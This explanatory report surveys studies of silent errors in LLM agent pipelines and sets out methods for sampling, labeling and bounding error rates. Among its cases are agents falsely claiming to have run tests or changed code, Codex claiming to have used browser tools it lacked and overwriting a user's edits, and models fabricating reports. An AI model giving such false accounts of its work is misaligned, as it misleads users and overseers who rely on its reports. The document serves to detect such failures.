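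The agents used models released between 2023 and 2025, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, so the frequencies are now mainly of historical interest. System design also affected the frequencies. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

The labels are also too noisy to measure rare modes. On traces that experts had labeled, o1 agreed with them fairly well overall (κ = 0.77). Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply about two modes per trace, and a false alarm in about 3% of cases where the experts had not marked a mode. At two modes per trace, withheld information would appear in only about 2% of traces. The average false-alarm rate is higher than that, so the count can't show whether the mode is rare or nearly absent.

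### What annotators can't see in a trace

The figure of 0.85% for withheld information is low compared with the handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Liu, where losses were common. This is partly because Sun and colleagues built a vital condition into every task, while many of the runs that Cemri and colleagues collected may not have contained one.

The experimenters also knew what each message should have contained. An annotator has to work this out by comparing each message with everything the sender had read, and the traces the experts studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. In one case the annotators caught, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervising agent, and the repeated login failures were obvious. But if an agent leaves out the rule that a refund needs approval, the refund succeeds and nothing draws the annotator's attention to the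 message.

Lost information may also be counted under another failure mode. An agent that never received a rule can look as if it made an assumption, skipped a check or ignored another agent. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that withheld information, ignored input and lost context can produce similar behavior.

Sometimes the trace lacks the information that would reveal an error. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' diagnoses of IT incidents with the known causes. The agents often failed to fetch available evidence but seldom ignored evidence they had fetched. Someone who read only the trace might find a wrong diagnosis reasonable, because it fits everything the agent saw.

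### Research papers and bug reports

Where researchers look for failures also affects which ones they find. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub issues and pull requests, classifying each by type and stage of the work.

| Failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
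| The agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| The input had the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| The agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| The plan was faulty | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Any failure while carrying out the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Li and colleagues warn against treating these shares as the prevalence of failures in deployed agents. Developers usually open an issue after they notice something wrong, and the researchers searched GitHub for words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash", which a refund to the wrong order would not produce. Academic authors may write more about planning and reasoning because those subjects interest them.

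The GitHub records mostly date from before mid-2025, and two people who labeled the same samples agreed only moderately to substantially (κ of 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label). Even so, the comparison shows how much a fixed list of categories can leave out, since 67% of the records from papers and 63% of those from GitHub belong to types with no counterpart among MAST's 14 modes. Many of these involve tools and outside services, while MAST makes finer distinctions between coordination problems.

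### Errors in runs that succeeded

A set of failed runs can't show how often agents make mistakes in runs that appear to succeed. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examines 1,828 multi-agent traces from both successful and failed runs. It counts "implicit failures", which are local errors that do not determine the result by themselves. A Gemini model found at least one in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3%) and 1,181 of 1,570 failed runs (75.2%).

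Most of these errors would not worry an engineer looking for false results. Failed tool calls made up 24.5% and unnecessary actions 16.4%. Malformed output, which schema checks are meant to catch, made up 0.2%. The agents corrected or worked around many errors, but in 17.6% of cases a later step relied on the error. The 258 successful runs contained 51 of these uncorrected errors, so at most 51 runs (20%) reached the right answer while still relying on a false premise.

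The label "implicit" was also unreliable, because some errors that the judge had marked as not decisive determined whether a run succeeded. Huang and colleagues took failed runs, replaced one error at a time with a correct step and let the agents continue. In MetaGPT, 47.2% of the repaired runs succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the agents continued from the original step. Repairs gave large gains in four of the seven setups and no clear gain in the other three.

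The judge may also have missed the most relevant cases. Two people audited 45 traces and found 21 errors that the judge had not reported. Several were false claims in long programming runs, such as saying that tests had passed when the agent had not run them, or continuing as if it had changed code that was unchanged.

Security researchers have measured one kind of well-formed error more directly. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, had seven agent frameworks write or repair Python code in tasks with a known security risk. They put each result through four levels of checks:

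1. The code has valid syntax.
2. It passes the available functional tests.
3. A program that scans for insecure patterns finds no serious problem.
4. A scoring rule finds no likely route for an attack, such as user input that reaches a system command.

A result was a candidate silent failure if it passed the first two levels and failed at least one of the other two. A researcher examined each candidate. In 1,030 traces, the researchers confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5%. In one of these failures, the agent had to fix code that ran a command built from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The code passed the tests because they used only harmless input.

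The agents left out a required protection in 48.2% of the confirmed cases, introduced a new weakness in 30.6%, and added a protection that was too weak in 21.2%. Omissions, the closest match to a dropped step, therefore occurred in about 8% of all runs.

The 16.5% is a share of all 1,030 traces, including results that failed the first two levels, so the error rate among results that passed their tests would be higher. The researchers examined only flagged results, so the count omits any weakness that both automatic checks missed. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the tasks were risky by design, so the rate for current agents on ordinary programming could be much lower.

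### What the counts support for each class

The table gives the most useful range for each class. The last column rates how well that range would predict the rate in a current pipeline doing ordinary work.

| Class | Range | Denominator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | 13–32% | runs by Ji and colleagues' agents, on requests that ranged from precise to deliberately vague | very low |
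| Wrong value | 6–20% | calls by Tzanis and Klontzas's small models, counting only invented values | low |
| Misread or misleading tool result | 21–34% | failed runs in Barke and colleagues' four groups, counting only misread results | low as a rate, moderate as a sign that the class is a leading cause of failure |
| Stale observation | no estimate | none | none |
| Dropped step | 18–33% | failed runs in the same four groups, including unplanned actions | low as a rate, moderate as a leading cause |
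| Loss at a handoff | about 1% | failure labels in Cemri and colleagues' traces | very low, and probably an undercount |
| Misread goal | 7–49% | failed runs in the same four groups, including underspecified requests | low |

A reader can't rank the classes by these percentages, because each one is a share of a different set of cases. The range for misread goals depends heavily on underspecified requests and would be 0% to 15% without them.

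The large collections share some traces. Huang and colleagues took 1,048 of theirs from the MAST collection, and Barke and colleagues took 35 from it. Two of these studies may therefore agree partly because they include some of the same runs.

When a run has failed, the evidence supports checking first for misread tool results and dropped steps. The evidence is much less useful for runs that passed, so engineers have to measure the error rate in those runs directly.

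### Sampling runs that passed

The rate of a class among all runs has two parts:

*P*(class) = *P*(failed) × *P*(class | failed) + *P*(passed) × *P*(class | passed),

where the vertical bar means "among runs that". Suppose 10% of a shop's runs fail visibly, and a misread result causes 30% of those failures. That contributes 3 percentage points. If 5% of the runs that passed also contain a misread result, they contribute another 4.5 points, more than the visible failures do. Studies of failed runs estimate only the first part.

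An engineer can estimate the second part by drawing a random sample from the runs that passed every local check and ended with a report of success. Customer complaints are a poor substitute because they come only from people who noticed a problem.

A simple random sample may contain few of the riskiest runs. If refunds make up 5% of the runs, the engineer could review 100 refund runs and 100 others, then weight the results. Six errors among the refunds and one among the others give

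0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%.

Without the weights, seven errors in 200 runs would suggest a rate of 3.5%.

### Labeling the sample

The reviewer has to compare each run with evidence that the agent didn't produce. Depending on the class, this could be the customer's records, a second query to the tool's source, the history of changes to a record, the written policy, the sender's full record or an answer from the person who made the request. Some of this evidence may no longer exist, so the reviewer can't always judge a run. If a reviewer finds six errors in 200 runs and can't decide about ten others, the observed rate is between 3% and 8%. Reporting only 3% would treat the undecided runs as correct.

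Barke and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 22 minutes labeling each run. At that pace, 200 runs would take about 73 hours. Runs that passed could take longer, since the reviewer doesn't know whether they contain an error.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. The reasoning is that if the second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, the second probably found about half of all errors.

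In Huang and colleagues' audit, two people found 21 unreported errors between them, but both found only five of these. If each person found 13, the estimated total is 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34 errors, so neither person would have found about 13 of them. This assumes that all 21 errors were real and that the two people missed errors independently. Errors that are hard for everyone to see would make the true total higher than this estimate.

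A model judge can reduce the work, but the sample must include runs that the judge cleared. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and reviewers confirm errors in 40 of them. They also review 100 of the 900 cleared runs and find errors in two, which suggests 18 among all 900. The estimated rate is then 58 in 1,000, or 5.8%. Reviewing only the flagged runs would have given 4.0%, the same kind of undercount as in Bai and colleagues' study.

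### Putting an interval on the rate

A sample gives only an approximate rate, so the engineer should report an interval with it. For *x* errors in *n* independent runs, let *p* = *x*/*n*. A common 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

Six errors in 200 runs give an estimate of 3% and an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. If 10,000 runs pass each month, between 140 and 640 of them may contain an error.

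A sample of 100 runs with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 runs is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 3%. For larger samples of *n* runs, the rate at which this chance falls to 5% is close to 3/*n*. The table extends the calculation to samples with a few errors. Each entry is the highest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing that many errors or fewer.

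| Errors found | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same task often share an error. Bai and colleagues drew their 1,030 traces from only 150 tasks, and similar insecure solutions appeared in different frameworks. If runs come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, a sample of *n* is worth about

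*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With 20 tasks, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 100 is worth only 33. A clean result then allows a rate of almost 9%.

The engineer can avoid most of this loss by reviewing one run from each of 100 tasks. If that isn't possible, a program can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole groups. When Li and colleagues resampled whole papers and code repositories, their 95% interval for a 46.6-point gap widened only slightly, from 39.4–53.2 to 39.1–53.6 points.

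One run per task is enough to estimate the overall rate but gives little information about any particular task. In Jha and colleagues' tests, the best model correctly diagnosed 89% of incidents in at least one of several attempts, but only 74% in most attempts. To find out whether an important task is reliable, an engineer has to run it repeatedly.

### From steps to whole runs

A rate per step can sound harmless when a run has many steps. If each step independently has a 2% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 30 steps is

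1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

To keep that chance to 3%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.1%. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, concluded that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer.

Errors in real steps are not independent, so the share of runs with an error depends on how the engineer measured the 2%. If it is the rate for steps with no earlier error, the 45% still holds. If it is an average over all steps, it includes errors that follow from earlier ones, so the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose 40% of the steps after a wrong step are also wrong, as Rahman and colleagues found in software engineering. An average of 2% then means an error rate of about 1.2% after a correct step, and about 31% of 30-step runs would contain an error.

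Many of those errors would do no lasting harm. If later steps relied on only 17.6% of them, the share Huang and colleagues found, an error rate of 2% per independent step would leave an uncorrected error in about 10% of runs. The 17.6% figure may be quite different in another pipeline, especially one where a single call can refund money or delete a file before a later step can correct the error. For such pipelines, labeling whole runs gives a more reliable estimate than calculating one from per-step error rates.

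## Finding the errors that reached a running system

An error in a running system lasts until someone notices it, because nobody has the right answer in advance to check results against, as researchers do in an experiment. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) recorded how long errors lasted in one personal assistant and who noticed them. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest, and sends the results to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord.

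Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, the assistant had 22 incidents with a silent phase, when it was failing but every automatic indicator looked healthy. By June 11, it had 4,286 unit tests, which test individual pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. The developers had added some of these checks in response to the incidents.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
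|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behavior of the operating system or environment | 1 | a text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for a week |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | a program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error message lost or stripped of its cause | 5 | a summary left out checks that had crashed and announced that every rule held |
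| Error turned into false content | 4 | an error page became an industry analysis |
| Skipped operational step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see | 8 | a finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Most of these faults were in the code around the models, so the counts don't measure how common the seven classes of agent error are. Wu reports that faults lasted from 13 hours to 60 days without raising an alarm, although one of the outages described lasted only nine hours.

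The 13-hour silence began when an agent saved some notes in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The action was well-formed, but the agent had accidentally chosen a filename with a special meaning in the assistant's software. Once the file contained text, the model answered each message with a short acknowledgment code. Another program removed the code before delivery, so the owner received no replies.

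During the 60-day silence, backups to an external disk were failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the developers read as normal. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, so readers can find errors that automatic checks miss. The first clue was often vague, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, but any fault that a test caught in time would not have become a silent failure, so these figures don't show which method finds more errors overall.

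The same caution applies to an audit of the first 15 incidents. The governance checks that existed beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the fault involved something that no check had ever covered. The audit included only incidents that had happened, so the earlier checks may have prevented others. By the developers' own assessment, the checks they added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind in 13 cases (87%).

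A passing check may also have tested nothing. Whenever the developers add a check, they break the rule it covers to see whether the check fails. During one of these trials, they found that 67 existing checks had passed for months while running empty code.

The owner now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed. Wu also has a language model review the previous day's output. The model has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a message had been cut off when it had been given only a sample of the text.

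### How an error page became a news report

One of the assistant's nightly jobs uses a language model to extract findings from about 290 notes, then uses a model to look for themes across them. One night, the job went wrong in six steps.

1. A note copied from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character made the program stop partway through writing its request to the model, so it sent incomplete JSON.
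3. The receiving program rejected the request with status code 400, which means a bad request.
4. A logging function printed the error on the same output channel that the job used for findings.
5. The job saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a finding from the notes.
6. The second model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the owner.

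(Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) Unlike an API that silently ignores a filter, the receiving program here correctly reported an error, but the pipeline hid it by saving the error message as a finding. A type check on the finding would have passed because an error message is also a string. Under the sorting procedure, this is a misleading tool result.

Wu separates each incident into a trigger that starts it, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer, which is the missing safeguard that lets it go unnoticed.

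| Part | In this incident | What fixing it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | the malformed character | prevents this bad request, but not the next one with a different cause |
| Amplifier | error messages and findings shared a channel | keeps error messages out of the findings |
| Concealer | nothing tested whether a saved finding came from a note | makes the failure visible before the report goes out |

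The developers fixed the character handling, and they fixed the output channel with a short instruction to send error messages elsewhere. Wu considers the second fix more important. The concealer row applies Wu's definition to the incident. A suitable test would require each finding to identify its source note.

Two more incidents began with text in the wrong place. In one, a system alert had entered the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the owner to change a macOS security setting. In the other, a model that received a list of research papers announced a software release that had never happened. In Wu's fourth case of fabrication, the false content came from an ordinary script rather than a model. After a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it.

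### How far the production study can be trusted

The study covers one assistant on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. The owner and Claude, Anthropic's language model, developed the system together, wrote the incident reports and classified the failures. There were no independent reviewers. Claude also drafted the paper under the owner's supervision. The incident reports are public, so others can check the classification, but the owner and Claude chose what to write in them.

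Wu included only incidents with a silent phase and a completed report, so the study omits failures that were still silent when it ended. Some of those may already have lasted longer than 60 days. The incidents are useful examples of what can go wrong, but another system could have very different rates and discovery times.

### Bug reports and the dispute over where to fix them

Bug reports cover more systems, but *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, argues that they leave out many silent failures. Silent failures can still make up a large share of the reports.

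*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed issues from four projects: Codex and Gemini-CLI, which are ready-made agents from OpenAI and Google, and LangChain and CrewAI, which are frameworks for building agents. The study looked for bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. Of the 255 it found, 108 (42%) were silent errors and 71 were crashes. Silent errors made up 68% of these bugs in Codex but 11% in LangChain, which more often raises an exception when it can't read a model's response.

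In one silent error, Codex claimed to have tested a web page with the browser's developer tools. It had no access to those tools, and the log contained no calls to them. In a Gemini-CLI bug, the harness corrupted a valid argument. The model wrote a commit message (a short description of a code change) that had some words in backticks. The command shell treated those words as a command and removed them from the message.

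Users and developers often had different views on where to fix such bugs.

| Where to fix it | Users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 163 | 62 |
| Model | 7 | 39 |
| Both | 5 | – |
| No clear position | 80 | 116 |
| No reply | – | 38 |

The harness row counts merged code changes for developers, and proposed changes and complaints for users. The number of proposed changes is probably inflated because LangChain and CrewAI issues were included in the study only if they had a linked code change. Direct disagreement was uncommon. In 19 issues (7%), users wanted a change to the harness but developers attributed the problem to the model. More often, users got no clear answer.

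In one of the disputes, Codex had overwritten a user's edits. The user suggested recording the file's version and checking it before each change, much as databases do to protect records. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem had to be solved in the model. The two positions are compatible, since a better model might cause fewer overwrites and a working version check would block the rest. An engineer should therefore record both the model response that started an error and the harness code that let it through.

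### Tracing a known failure to one step

When an engineer knows that a run failed, AgentRx, a three-stage diagnostic tool by Barke and colleagues, can help find the step from which the agent never recovered.

First, a language model writes constraints, which are conditions that the run should meet. Some apply to the whole run and come from the tool schemas and any written policy. Others come from the task and the results up to a given step. Each constraint has a guard that determines when it applies and an assertion to test. For example, the guard might select refund calls, and the assertion might require that the customer has already agreed.

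Next, AgentRx tests each applicable constraint with either code or a language model. It saves the violations in a log:

*V* = { (*k*, *C*, *e*) : constraint *C* applies at step *k*, and evidence *e* shows a violation }.

Finally, a language model judge reads the run and the log and identifies the first step with enough evidence to explain the failure. It may ignore violations that seem irrelevant, and it can use a checklist of questions about each category of failure.

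In one run, an agent looked up a shop's T-shirts and told the customer that 11 options were available. AgentRx generated a constraint requiring this number to match the tool's result. Its code counted the variants marked as available, got a different number, and logged a violation at step 7. The agent had also failed to verify the customer's identity at step 3, but Barke and colleagues present the run as an example of a misread tool result.

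The check can also be wrong. The code looks for a number directly before the word "available" and, if it finds none, takes the first number in the message. If the agent wrote "I found 2 styles with 11 options", the code would compare the wrong number, 2.

### How often AgentRx finds the right step

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx achieved an average relative gain of 75% over an earlier method they adapted to the same task. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 42.7% on *τ*-bench (a relative gain of 127%) and from 64.3% to 82.5% on Flash, the system for diagnosing cloud incidents (28%). The relative gain on *τ*-bench is larger partly because the starting accuracy was low, and AgentRx still identified the wrong step in most runs there.

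The table shows how often AgentRx and the same judge working alone named the exact step that the human annotators chose. This comparison gives a better idea of what the added evidence contributes. The bottom row weights each group by its number of runs.

| Failed runs | Judge alone | Judge with checklist and log | Best version for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *τ*-bench (39) | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
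| Flash (42) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Two earlier datasets (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| All 170 | 49% | 54% | 56% |

The last column is optimistic because it uses whichever version did best in each group. For Flash, that version had the checklist but no violation log. Flash runs are also short, with a median of three steps, which makes the right step easier to find. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* earlier reported a gain of 23.6 percentage points over prompting a model directly. In the table, the checklist and log together add at most 10 points in any group.

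AgentRx can still save time by showing an engineer a likely step and evidence to check. A cheaper version that writes all its constraints at once costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. But a real violation can point to the wrong cause. In one Flash run, a database endpoint had failed, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had written its query.

### Why this doesn't establish that a run is sound

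All 170 runs in the test had failed, and the judge had to say why. Its ten possible answers included "inconclusive" but not "no error", so the results don't show how often the tool would flag a sound run. If 3% of runs contained an error and the tool flagged 10% of the sound ones, most of its flags would be false even if it caught every error.

AgentRx can also miss errors that leave no sign in the trace. If the shop's service returned the wrong list of T-shirts and the agent counted it correctly, the T-shirt check would pass. When AgentRx uses a language model to test a constraint, it instructs the model to mark the constraint as passed if the evidence is missing or unclear. This reduces false alarms, but a pass may reflect a lack of evidence.

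### Choosing which runs to review

An engineer who wants to find errors in runs believed sound should draw from several sources:

- a random sample of runs that passed every check and reported success
- additional runs with costly or irreversible actions, such as refunds and deletions
- runs with warning signs that a program can search for, such as an empty search followed by a confident answer, a claimed action with no matching call, or error text in a field meant for content
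- the messages that users received that week, read without the trace
- scheduled runs that should have happened but left no record

Only randomly drawn runs, weighted where necessary, count toward the estimated error rate. A scheduled job that never ran has no trace to review, so the engineer needs to compare the schedule with the log to find it.

### Reviewing a run

Before opening the trace, the reviewer should use the original request to write down the expected result, then compare it with what the user received and with the records the agent changed. Even if the result is right, the reviewer has to check for skipped steps.

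Each class of error requires different outside evidence.

| Class | Evidence to fetch | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong referent | every matching record, from a search without a limit | Did the request and context identify this one? |
| Wrong value | the original request, the tool's units and defaults, and an independent calculation | Where did each value come from? |
| Misread or misleading tool result | the full response before any cuts, and a second source or query | Was the result right, and did the agent read it correctly? |
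| Stale observation | the change history of every record behind the decision | Was the information still true when the action took effect? |
| Dropped step | the policy in force that day, the tool's own log and the final records | Did each required step happen, in the right order? |
| Loss at a handoff | everything the sender had read, and the message it sent | Did a condition disappear or become weaker? |
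| Misread goal | earlier messages, past practice or the requester's answer | Is this the outcome that the person wanted? |

A reviewer who finds an error should use the six sorting questions to identify its class, then search for other runs with the same fault. If the reviewer cannot decide about a run, they should note what evidence was missing so that the developers can start saving it.

### What to record

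Wu recommends that every incident report include how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Here is an invented record for the lamp exchange in which the price rose before the agent acted.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for review | random sample of successful exchanges |
| Expected result | no exchange, because the extra charge exceeds $50 |
| Actual result | exchange completed, with an extra charge of $56 |
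| Outside evidence | price history: $42 on October 1, $48 from 8 a.m. on October 2 |
| Class and step | stale observation, at the exchange call at 10 a.m. on October 2 |
| Trigger | the price rise |
| Amplifier | the exchange tool had no field for the customer's limit |
| Concealer | the tool reported success, and no check compared the charge with the limit |
| Time to discovery | four days |
| Found by | a reviewer |
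| Other runs affected | two more exchanges that morning |

In a pipeline with several agents, the record should also include which agent introduced the error and at what stage. Bai and colleagues record both for silent security failures.

The engineer should save the trace along with the versions of the model, instructions and harness. The trace should include the exact model response that led to the error, because the model may not give the same response again. Chen and colleagues suggest replaying the saved response in tests to check whether a changed harness handles it correctly. For the lamp exchange, developers could replay the original call with the higher price and confirm that the shop's server now rejects it.
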